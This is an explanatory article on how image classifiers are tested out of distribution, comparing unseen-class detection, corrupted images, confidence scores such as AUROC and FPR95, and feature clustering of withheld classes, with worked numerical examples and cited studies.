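# Unseen classes and corrupted images as tests of how image classifiers behave out of distribution

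## Two ways a test image can differ from the training data

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "horse". Most are neural networks, which learn from a large collection of labelled examples called the training set. Researchers have two standard ways to test such a network on pictures unlike its training data. They can show it a kind of object absent from the training set, such as a fox, or a familiar object in a damaged picture, such as a cat under heavy noise or blur. Both are called out-of-distribution (OOD) testing, because the test pictures come from a different distribution than the training pictures. A good result differs between the two tests because the list has a correct label for the cat but none for the fox.

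For each picture the network computes one number per label, the logit; a higher logit means stronger support for that label. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier answers with the label that has the largest value, here "cat", and that value is the softmax confidence. This is the simplest confidence score, a number that ranks inputs by how much one should trust the answer. The outputs sum to one whatever the picture shows, so they cannot all be near zero, even when no label fits. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same confidence of 0.67, although every label has far weaker support.

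Developers ordinarily test a classifier by splitting a labelled dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. This test involves neither unseen classes nor corrupted images, and the share of correct answers is called the clean accuracy. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a random split reasonable enough when test and training images come independently from the same distribution. When they do not, the test's designer has to decide which difference to create, how to create it, and whether any model could cope with it.

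Here $p(x)$ is how often each picture $x$ appears, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label $y$ given that picture. Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the training dogs sit in front of grass and the test dog wears a raincoat against a dark background. Researchers can create covariate shift deliberately with corruptions, which are synthetic changes, such as noise, blur or compression, that should not change the label.

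Semantic shift is a change in which categories appear. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in $p(y \mid x)$ and give the example of a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. The definition fits this example a little awkwardly, because if the training distribution has no fox pictures, it has no $p(y \mid x)$ for them to compare with the one at test time. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing label sets. It defines semantic shift as the case where some test pictures have labels outside the training list. A category missing from that list is an unseen class.

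An image can differ in both ways at once, as a blurred photo of a fox does when the training data contains no foxes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) therefore treats the two shifts as separate axes. Some attributes of an image determine its category, others can vary without changing it, and either set can shift away from its training distribution. The phrase "out of distribution" alone does not specify which set has shifted. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

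### When no answer on the list is right

A corrupted image of a cat still has a correct label, "cat", so accuracy has its usual meaning. A fox has no correct label on a list of cats, dogs and horses, so accuracy on foxes is undefined. A score of zero would wrongly imply that a better classifier with the same list could have scored higher. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) similarly points out that no system can be robust to an unknown class, since robustness is the ability to keep answering correctly under a shift. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses covariate shift, such as corruption, mainly to evaluate generalisation, and holds that a model should make no prediction under semantic shift, where the class is new.

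So for the fox, the experimenter usually checks whether the confidence score drops instead. There is reason to doubt that it will, because training rewards a network for telling cats from dogs, and that task doesn't require low confidence on an aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on its own classes cannot be expected to identify OOD inputs, and they see no simple fix. Even without a guarantee from training, confidence may still drop often enough to be useful, so the experimenter has to measure it.

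The standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. Suppose three pictures of familiar classes get confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three pictures of foxes get 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40. There are nine ways to pair a familiar picture with a fox picture. The familiar picture at 0.95 scores higher than all three foxes, and those at 0.80 and 0.60 each score higher than two. The familiar picture therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. A tie would count as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

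The name AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) comes from another way to calculate the same number. As a cut-off moves down through the six scores, the curve plots the share of familiar pictures above it against the share of foxes above it. The area under that curve is again seven ninths. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and does not determine a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.58, a system would keep all three familiar pictures and let one fox through. With a cut-off of 0.90, it would stop every fox but lose two of the three familiar pictures.

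Guille-Escuret and colleagues used softmax confidence to separate ordinary test photographs from photographs of unseen classes. They obtained an average AUROC of 0.91 with a vision transformer and 0.67 with ResNet-50, an older type of network. Both had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The pessimism of Li and colleagues looks fair for ResNet-50 but somewhat too strong for the vision transformer.

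An experimenter can also compute an AUROC for clean against corrupted images, or for right answers against wrong ones, and the choice of groups matters a good deal when a study tests both unseen classes and corrupted images. Experimenters can check whether a score drops for either kind of image, but they can measure accuracy only when the classifier's list of classes includes the right answer. A low score also doesn't show which kind of shift caused it. Jaziri and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as training data and found that common detectors separated shifted from ordinary inputs well, but that the scores for different kinds of shift overlapped heavily.

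### Hard cases

Withholding a class from training makes it an unseen class only if the classifier's labels don't cover it. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown an ape whose breed was missing from the training set. The paper treats this as covariate shift, because "ape" is still the right answer. If the labels were individual breeds, the same photograph would show an unseen class. Jaeger and colleagues built a test of the first kind from CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes are grouped into broader super-classes. They trained on the super-class labels and left out one random class from each super-class, so every withheld image still had a correct label. When reading a study that withholds classes, it therefore helps to check what the labels were.

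A photograph blurred into an even grey smear does not meet Jaeger and colleagues' criterion for covariate shift, that an image "can still be assigned to one of the training categories". Such heavy blurring changes $p(y \mid x)$ as well as $p(x)$, because it turns many different sharp photographs into almost the same smear. If half the originals were cats and half dogs, the probability of "cat" given the smear is 0.5, whereas for each sharp photograph it was close to 0 or 1. Accuracy can still be computed, because a benchmark such as ImageNet-C (corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs) keeps the label of the original. But no classifier could beat 50% on these smears, so errors on them would not be evidence of a weakness that a better classifier could avoid.

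A photograph of a dog next to a cat contains only familiar classes, but it also lacks a single correct label. Guille-Escuret and colleagues count either answer as an error. A more lenient scoring rule could accept both, which would make accuracy well defined again. Against this, they would presumably cite their example of a system for detecting dangerous objects, which labels a picture of a knife and a hat "hat" and so passes it as safe. Whether such an image resembles a corrupted image or an unseen class depends on the scoring rule, and neither shift describes it well.

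To study images containing more than one class, researchers picked 17 classes that ImageNet shares with CoCo, a collection of everyday scenes. They kept the 2,000 scenes in which the second-largest of these classes filled the most space. Softmax confidence separated these scenes from ordinary ImageNet pictures with an AUROC of 0.72 for the vision transformer and 0.68 for ResNet-50. The second object seems to lower the confidence score, rather than the difference in style between CoCo and ImageNet, because every method they tried gave near-chance results on a control set of CoCo scenes with only one of the classes.

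### Three meanings of "extrapolation"

Both tests could be described as testing how a classifier extrapolates, but "extrapolate" has at least three meanings. All of them treat an image as a point in space. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

In the geometric sense, a classifier extrapolates when the test point lies outside the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition nearly every test on high-dimensional data is extrapolation. They start from a theorem about points spread uniformly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of $N$ earlier ones unless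 $N$ exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. At 100 dimensions this threshold is about 11 trillion points, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

Photographs do not fill a ball evenly, so the theorem alone shows little about them. Balestriero and colleagues also checked real datasets, including the features of a trained network (the numbers in its later layers). With ten randomly chosen features, 92% of CIFAR test images fell inside the hull, compared with 21% for twenty features and practically none for thirty. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lies outside the hull in pixel space. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while the average distance between two training images was 4,838, so the gap is too large to be rounding error.

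Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that these are the wrong spaces to examine. He compressed the last hidden layer of several small networks from 128 dimensions to eight, or even four, and the networks could still classify images. In these smaller spaces, most test points lay inside the hull of the training data. The findings are compatible because a nonlinear transformation can move a point from outside a hull to inside it.

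Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make points appear to lie inside the hull when they don't. They demonstrated this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers this concern by showing that the compressed space keeps what the network needs to classify, but it doesn't show that the hull in that space is the one that matters. In practical terms, the two sides nearly agree that whether an image lies inside the hull is a poor guide to whether the classifier will be right.

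Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training points predicted correct answers better, so extrapolation can also be defined as classifying images that are far from every training point. That definition depends on how one measures distance. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 20 levels out of 255 in every colour value moves it about 1,110 units in pixel space, ignoring values capped at 255. By Yousefzadeh's measurements, the two closest training images are only 701 units apart. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, adds that two images can be close in pixel space but far apart in a network's features, or the reverse. A claim that an input is "far from the training data" therefore means little unless its author says which space the distance is measured in.

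A classifier also extrapolates, in a probabilistic sense, when the input lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of images that the process behind the training data could produce. A new cat photograph from the same source is in the support but usually outside the convex hull of the training images. Averaging a cat photograph and a truck photograph from the training set gives an image that is in the hull by definition but almost certainly outside the support. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) works with supports and proves results under assumptions about how much probability a small region can hold. Such assumptions are hard to check for photographs because only a finite sample is available.

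Neither test reveals much about extrapolation beyond the convex hull of the training images, since ordinary test images already lie outside it. Fading an image towards the average training image will normally even bring it inside the hull while making it harder to recognise. Distance is a more promising measure. An experimenter can corrupt one image at increasing severity, measure how far it moves in a stated space, and see where accuracy falls. The experimenter can also measure distance for images from unseen classes, but not accuracy, because the classifier has no correct label to give them.

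The unseen-class test most directly examines behavior outside the support of the training distribution, because the experimenter chooses which classes to leave out of the training data. If foxes are left out, a fox in the background of a training photograph would weaken the claim that fox images lie outside the support. Corrupted images lie outside it only if no training images have similar corruption, and large photo collections usually contain some blurred and noisy images.

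## Withholding whole classes and asking whether the classifier notices

An experimenter can create unseen classes from any labelled dataset by leaving some of its classes out of training. With CIFAR-10, the usual procedure is to pick six of the ten classes at random and train the network only on those, so it has six possible labels. At test time, the experimenter shows the network new images from all ten classes, records a confidence score for each image, and computes the AUROC between images of the six known classes and images of the four withheld ones. The result depends on which classes are withheld, so researchers usually average it over five different splits.

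Removing every image of a class from the training set may not make that class unseen, because many networks are pre-trained on a larger dataset that may contain it. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Open-Set Recognition* when they withheld species of birds and models of cars and aircraft. ImageNet contains some of the same classes, so they started from a network pre-trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes.

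### Open-set recognition and OOD detection

The test belongs to a task called open-set recognition, which Scheirer and others formalised in 2013. Under their definition, a system should minimise a weighted sum of two risks. One is the risk of mislabelling a known class. The other is open space risk, which *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) describes as the risk of giving a known label to points in regions of the input space with no known examples. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of benchmarks, accordingly requires an open-set system both to classify the known classes accurately and to detect the unknown ones.

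Unlike open-set recognition, OOD detection doesn't require the system to classify the images it accepts. A system trained on cats and dogs that rejects every fox but confuses cats with dogs does well at OOD detection and badly at open-set recognition. OOD images can also differ from the training data in any respect, whereas open-set recognition concerns only new categories. Some OOD protocols also let the developer train on example outliers. In practice the two fields share many datasets, so the name a paper gives its task doesn't reliably show what it tested.

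### Scores and cut-offs

Papers on open-set recognition call the softmax confidence the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$. The maximum logit score, $\max_k z_k$, skips the softmax step, so it differs between logits of 2, 1 and 0 and logits of −8, −9 and −10, which give the same softmax confidence. Vaze and colleagues recommend the maximum logit because images of unseen classes tend to produce smaller feature values in the network, and softmax discards much of this size information. Switching to it raised their AUROC on each of the six standard tests they used, by 0.003 to 0.035.

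A deployed system also needs a cut-off, and the usual measure of performance at a cut-off is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95). The experimenter sets the cut-off so that 95% of known-class images pass, then counts the share of unseen-class images that also pass. Suppose 20 pictures of cats, dogs and horses get confidence scores, and the two lowest are 0.41 and 0.58. A cut-off of 0.58 keeps 19 of the 20, or 95%. If ten fox pictures score 0.93, 0.81, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52, 0.47, 0.44, 0.39, 0.35 and 0.30, four of them pass, and the FPR95 is 40%.

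This measure is sensitive to a few badly scored known images. If the picture at 0.58 had scored 0.45, the cut-off would drop to 0.45, six foxes would pass and the FPR95 would rise to 60%. The AUROC would fall by only 0.01, since two of the 200 pairs would change order.

### Which classes to withhold, and how many

Withholding a single class from CIFAR-10 leaves a classifier much like the original, but the result applies only to that class. Trucks, for instance, resemble automobiles more closely than frogs resemble any other class. Withholding 40% of the classes gives a more varied test, but it also makes the classification task easier and leaves less training data.

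Scheirer and others proposed a number, openness, for how open a test is. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) gives it as

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

where the three counts are the classes used in training, the classes present at test time, and the classes the system has to recognise. Withholding one CIFAR-10 class gives $1 - \sqrt{18/19}$, or about 0.03, and withholding four gives 0.13. The table sets openness beside the AUROC that Vaze and colleagues obtained with the maximum logit score.

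| Test | Known classes | Unseen classes | Openness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 0.33 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 | 0.63 | 0.965 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 0.57 | 0.830 |

Openness is a poor guide to difficulty here. CIFAR+50 is far more open than the CIFAR-10 test, yet classifiers get a higher AUROC on it, probably because of the classes it uses. In Vaze and colleagues' example, the known classes are aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and the unseen ones include bees, porcupines and babies.

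A direct test of the effect of similarity used the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes as known and drew unseen classes from a larger version of the database. ImageNet arranges its categories in a tree, in which "elephant" sits under "placental", then "mammal", then "vertebrate". The path lengths from each candidate class to all 1,000 known classes were added up, and the totals were used to choose 1,000 distant classes (the "Easy" split) and 1,000 close ones ("Hard"). With a ResNet-50 and the maximum logit, AUROC was 0.787 on Easy and 0.728 on Hard. That difference is about ten times the drop from increasing the number of randomly chosen unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000, which was only about 0.006. Choosing classes at random is still reasonable for estimating performance on a typical missing class, but it is a poor guide to performance on classes that are easily confused with the known ones.

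Many experimenters avoid retraining by taking their unseen classes from a different dataset, for example by testing a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of house numbers. But the two datasets differ in more than their categories, and the score may reflect those other differences.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) point out in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that a detector tuned to separate dataset A from dataset B, and then tested on the same two datasets, may have learned only what B looks like. They propose tuning on A and B and testing on A and a third dataset, C. Over 308 such triplets, accuracy was lower than two-dataset tests suggested, and it approached chance as the images became larger and more realistic. The criticism applies fully to detectors that learn from example outliers, but mostly not to an AUROC for plain softmax confidence, which needs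 no tuning.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect unseen classes better?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at detecting unseen ones. They trained a small network on the standard tests with plain softmax confidence and with two versions of ARPL, a specialised method that learns, for each class, a point representing what the class is not. Across datasets and methods, clean accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.95. On ImageNet, across several families of networks, the correlation was 0.88 for the Hard split and 0.63 for the Easy one. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

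They then tried to use the link by improving the baseline's training. On TinyImageNet, longer training, stronger random alterations of the training images and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty) raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.577 to 0.827. The same changes raised the stronger version of ARPL from 0.782 to 0.825. Averaged over all six tests, the improved ARPL's AUROC was within 0.0003 of that of the maximum logit score. The paper's most secure finding seems to be that much of the apparent advantage of specialised methods came from comparing them with a badly trained baseline.

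The causal claim is weaker. The 0.95 covers several datasets, and differences between them may produce part of it. Handwritten digits, for example, are easy both to classify and to tell apart from withheld digits. Label smoothing and longer training can also change confidence directly, rather than through accuracy. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers are better calibrated, meaning that they are right about 70% of the time when their confidence is 0.7. But calibration concerns images whose correct label is on the list, so it doesn't constrain the classifier's confidence on an image of a fox.

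There is also a simpler explanation, which follows from splitting the AUROC by whether the classifier labels the known image correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) uses this decomposition, where $a$ is clean accuracy:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose images that the classifier labels correctly outscore images from unseen classes 90% of the time, and images that it mislabels do so 55% of the time. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% then lifts the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.865, even though the classifier is no better at separating unseen classes from the images it gets right. The same decomposition casts doubt on some newer scores. *ImageNet-OOD* attributes 71.6% of the AUROC gain from one of them, ViM, to images of known classes that the classifier mislabels. ViM is better at accepting these images, which few users would want.

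Later studies found limits to the link between accuracy and detection. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* trained ResNet-18 networks in several configurations and concluded that the linear relation may not hold when the unseen images come from other datasets. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models trained in different ways, averaging results over many detection methods. Detection improved with clean accuracy up to about 76%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, and then declined. Even below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was only 0.38.

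These results are probably compatible with those of Vaze and colleagues, who found their near-perfect correlation in networks of one family. The 56 models differed in their training strategies, and raising accuracy with a new training strategy may affect confidence differently from raising it with a bigger network. Vaze and colleagues' large gains on TinyImageNet also started from a weak baseline, which fits the rising part of the curve. If a modern classifier already has high clean accuracy, a further gain in that accuracy is not good evidence of better detection.

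### ImageNet-O and the choice of images

One can also choose difficult images rather than difficult classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They removed the 1,000 standard classes from the full ImageNet database and ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images. They kept the images that it assigned to one of the standard classes with high confidence, then selected clear photographs by hand. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images, which they test against ordinary images from 200 of the standard classes.

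The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off for rejecting an image varies. Precision is the share of rejected images that come from unseen classes, and recall is the share of unseen-class images that the system rejects. Unlike AUROC, AUPR has a chance level that depends on the mix of images. With 2,000 unseen-class images and 10,000 ordinary ones, it is 16.67%. A ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below chance, a ResNet-152 scored 18.0%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 24.8%.

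The ResNet-50 figure is almost no evidence of how a ResNet-50 treats unseen classes in general, because the selection kept only the images it failed on. The selection also biases comparisons between networks. Suppose two equally good networks are each overconfident on 10% of unseen-class images, with half of those images in common. If an experimenter selects the images that fool network A, then A fails on all of them and B on only half. Selecting with B would reverse the ranking.

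Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that the overlap between networks is large. Every network they tested stayed far below the maximum of 100%, including transformers, which are designed quite differently from ResNets. That is good evidence of shared weaknesses, but it doesn't make a lead of two or three points meaningful, since a network may gain those points just by making different mistakes from ResNet-50. Oddly, the maximum logit score did slightly worse than softmax confidence on ImageNet-O across more than ten models, even though selecting the images by softmax confidence should, if anything, have put softmax confidence at a disadvantage.

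Newer models give a clearer sign that ImageNet-O's difficulty is partly specific to older networks. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) tested a large version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. With a softmax-based score, CLIP reached an AUROC of 0.913 on ImageNet-O, whose images were selected to fool ResNet-50, and 0.888 on NINCO, a set its makers checked by hand to exclude ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-O was therefore the easier of the two sets for this model.

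### When the list of classes is text

The test also means something different for CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a list of written class names that the user can change without retraining. The "unseen" classes are missing only from this list. Nobody withheld them from the training data, which very likely contained pictures of many of them. A good result therefore shows that CLIP can detect when a picture fits none of the listed names, but not how it handles kinds of objects absent from its training data.

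Adding every noun in the dictionary to the list would probably not solve the problem. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that longer lists lowered both classification accuracy and detection of unseen classes. The paper also found that more accurate vision-language classifiers tended to detect unseen classes better, as Vaze and colleagues would predict. It found no clear relation for models that locate objects within a picture, and the one most accurate on known classes was the worst at the open-set task.

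Extra names can still help if the system uses them to reject pictures rather than to label them. *ClusterMine* scores a picture by the share of its total similarity to a large vocabulary of names that goes to names related to the known classes. It finds the related names by grouping the training images, so it doesn't need the official list. On NINCO it raised CLIP's AUROC from 0.888 to 0.929 and cut the FPR95 from 49% to 30%, so it still accepted nearly a third of the unseen-class images despite the high AUROC.

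Unseen classes that were close to the known ones remained difficult to detect. Adaloglou and colleagues also tested a smaller CLIP model on the Hard ImageNet split, where their method had an AUROC of 0.763 and accepted 68.5% of the unseen-class images at the standard cut-off.

### What a high score shows

A high AUROC shows that the chosen score is usually lower for these withheld classes than for the known ones. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this can happen without the network representing the withheld classes as something new. Long and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell 100 dog breeds apart, then showed it pictures of things that were not dogs. Softmax confidence separated these from the known breeds with an AUROC of 0.952, although no training label had anything to do with the difference between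 dogs and other things. Long and colleagues think confidence was low because the pictures contained none of the features that distinguish breeds. Some researchers extend this account to detection in general, attributing low confidence to the absence of familiar features.

The same network had an AUROC of 0.740 on 26 dog breeds missing from its training set. When Long and colleagues instead merged the 100 training breeds into one class, "dog", and trained on it alongside 99 other kinds of object, the AUROC for new breeds fell to 0.514. "Dog" is still the right answer for these breeds, so, as with the apes and bears, the near-chance score isn't a failure. The drop shows how much the score depends on the labels the network had to learn.

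Li and colleagues object more generally that detectors of this kind measure uncertainty, which is not the same as being out of distribution. A classifier may have low confidence on a blurry husky because it could be a malamute, and high confidence on a fox that closely resembles one breed. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training on example outliers do not remove this mismatch. A score that works on foxes may be enough for someone who only needs to filter out foxes, whatever it measures. The objection matters more if that person relies on the score for untested classes.

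A low score is also inconclusive about what the network represents. On the Hard ImageNet split, Long and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.721 with softmax confidence and 0.772 with the best of the ten scores they tried. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's features as input, to separate known-class from unseen-class images, and it reached 0.968. The probe is not a usable detector, because they trained it on half of the unseen-class images, and it may have relied on differences unrelated to category. Still, the features held far more information for separating the two groups than any of the ten scores extracted.

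## Whether a classifier's features separate classes it never saw

Withheld classes also allow a test that ignores the classifier's labels. The experimenter collects the features of images from several unseen classes at one of the network's layers and checks whether foxes, say, form one group and wolves another. This test checks whether the unseen classes are separate from each other, whereas Long and colleagues' linear probe separated known classes from unseen ones.

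Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs has only two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Its last layer computes a logit of $h_1$ for "dog" and $-h_1$ for "cat", and ignores $h_2$. An experimenter shows it three foxes and three wolves.

| Image | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Label given | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox 1 | 2 | 3 | dog | 0.982 |
| Fox 2 | 2 | 4 | dog | 0.982 |
| Fox 3 | 3 | 4 | dog | 0.998 |
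| Wolf 1 | 2 | −3 | dog | 0.982 |
| Wolf 2 | 2 | −4 | dog | 0.982 |
| Wolf 3 | 3 | −4 | dog | 0.998 |

The classifier labels all six animals "dog" with high confidence, yet the sign of $h_2$ separates the foxes from the wolves perfectly. If three real dogs have $h_1$ values of 2, 2 and 3, they get the same confidences as the foxes and wolves, so the AUROC for detecting the unseen classes is 0.5. Conversely, if every fox and wolf had features (0, 0), the classifier's confidence on each would be 0.5. They would be easy to detect as unseen, but their features would not distinguish foxes from wolves.

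Real networks can have many unused features like $h_2$. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features before its last layer and 1,000 logits. The output depends only on the differences between logits, and therefore on at most 999 combinations of the features. That leaves at least 1,049 independent directions in which the features can vary without changing the output. The experimenter has to measure whether this variation separates unseen classes.

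### Clustering, nearest neighbours and linear probes

Clustering uses the least label information. The usual algorithm, k-means, divides the points into a chosen number of groups, assigning each point to the group whose average is closest. The experimenter uses the true labels only afterwards, to score the result. A common score is normalised mutual information (NMI), usually defined as

$$\text{NMI}(C, Y) = \frac{2\, I(C; Y)}{H(C) + H(Y)}$$

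where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the clusters $C$ or true classes $Y$ are, and $I$ is the information that they share. NMI is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the clusters reveal nothing about the classes. It is not the percentage of images in the right group. With two equal classes and two clusters that are each 90% pure, NMI is only 0.53.

K-means favours compact, round groups, so it can give a poor score to classes that are well separated but spread out. Nearest-neighbour scoring avoids this by measuring the share of an image's closest neighbours that belong to its own class. It uses each neighbour's label but doesn't fit anything to the labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses more label information, since it predicts a new image's class from stored examples with known labels.

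A linear probe learns from labelled images of the unseen classes. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, it fits about two million weights. A high score therefore shows that weighted sums of the features can distinguish the classes after training on labels, but the images may not form visible groups without labels.

Researchers also use probes on classes the network was trained on. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) compares the test accuracy of a probe on a hidden layer with that of the whole network. This comparison is not possible for unseen classes, where only the probe's accuracy can be measured.

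Grouping images of unseen classes is also its own research task, called novel class discovery. *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?* (2025) studies it with classes defined by simple properties, such as an object's orientation or horizontal position. The paper measures accuracy on unseen classes alone and on seen and unseen classes together.

### A test with calligraphers

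Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification*, used clustering to compare seven networks. Their dataset has over 100,000 images of Chinese characters by 20 calligraphers, and each calligrapher is a class. All the images are ink on paper, so colour and background offer little help in telling the calligraphers apart. They took networks pre-trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them (trained them further) to recognise 15 of the calligraphers, then collected features for 500 images from each of the other five.

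They ran k-means on the features at each layer $i$ and defined a generalisation index as the best NMI over all layers:

$$g = \max_i \, \text{NMI}(C^{\,i}_{\text{unseen}}, C^{*})$$

Here $C^{\,i}_{\text{unseen}}$ is the clustering at layer $i$ and $C^{*}$ is the true assignment of images to calligraphers. The same index for the known calligraphers serves as a baseline.

| Network | Accuracy, known calligraphers | $g$, known | $g$, unseen |
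|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Swin | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| PViT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| CvT | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| PoolFormer | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

If the five classes are equal in size and the mistakes are spread evenly, even the lowest score for unseen calligraphers, an NMI of 0.62, corresponds to roughly 86% of images in the right cluster. An NMI of 0.79 corresponds to roughly 93%.

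Gerritz and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor predictor of this ability. The three networks with an accuracy of 0.99 have indices of 0.63, 0.67 and 0.79, which cover almost the whole range. As fine-tuning continued, accuracy rose steadily while $g$ sometimes levelled off or fell. But they had fine-tuned every network to high accuracy, so the comparison covers only accuracies from 0.95 to 0.99. The comparison is good evidence that networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ a lot in $g$, but much weaker evidence about whether a network with 70% accuracy would do worse than one with 95%.

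Deeper layers tended to separate the unseen calligraphers better, but the index did not rise steadily with depth. In ResNet-50, ViT, PViT and PoolFormer, an intermediate layer separated them best. A plausible reason is that training leads the last layers to keep features that distinguish the known calligraphers and discard some that would help distinguish the unseen ones.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores uses the labels of the unseen classes, so $g$ is a somewhat optimistic estimate. This choice may also favour networks with more layers to choose from. The table gives one value per network for one set of five calligraphers, so small differences, such as 0.62 against 0.63, mean little.

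Two checks supported the findings about depth. A nearest-neighbour score gave the same best layer as NMI in almost every case. Gerritz and colleagues also repeated the test with CIFAR-100, fine-tuning on 15 classes and withholding five kinds of flower that they considered absent from ImageNet. (One of the five was the orchid, but ImageNet includes an orchid, the yellow lady's slipper.) Each network's curve across layers kept a similar shape. Because the shape changed so little with the data, they attribute it to the networks' architecture.

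### Unseen classes at increasing distance

New calligraphers are all about equally unfamiliar to a network trained on other calligraphers. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-CoG to vary how much the unseen classes differ from the known ones. The known classes are the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and the unseen ones come from the full ImageNet database of 21,841 categories. Removing ancestors of the known classes, categories with too few images and some others left 5,146 candidates.

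They ranked these by Lin similarity, which uses the same tree of categories as Vaze and colleagues' path lengths. If $a$ is the lowest shared ancestor of categories $c_1$ and $c_2$, then

$$\text{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2 \times IC(a)}{IC(c_1) + IC(c_2)}, \qquad IC(c) = -\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of all categories that fall under $c$. Take two categories at the ends of branches in a tree of 1,000, each with $p = 1/1000$. If their shared ancestor covers 10 categories, their similarity is 0.67, and if it covers 100, it is 0.33. An unseen category's score is its similarity to the closest known class. The ranking gave five levels of 1,000 categories each, from the most similar (level 1) to the least (level 5).

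For each level, they froze the network and trained a linear probe on its features with up to 1,300 labelled images per category. They did the same for the known classes, so the accuracies are comparable. The table shows percentages for five of the 31 models.

| Model | Known classes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.3 | 64.8 | 58.5 | 54.7 |
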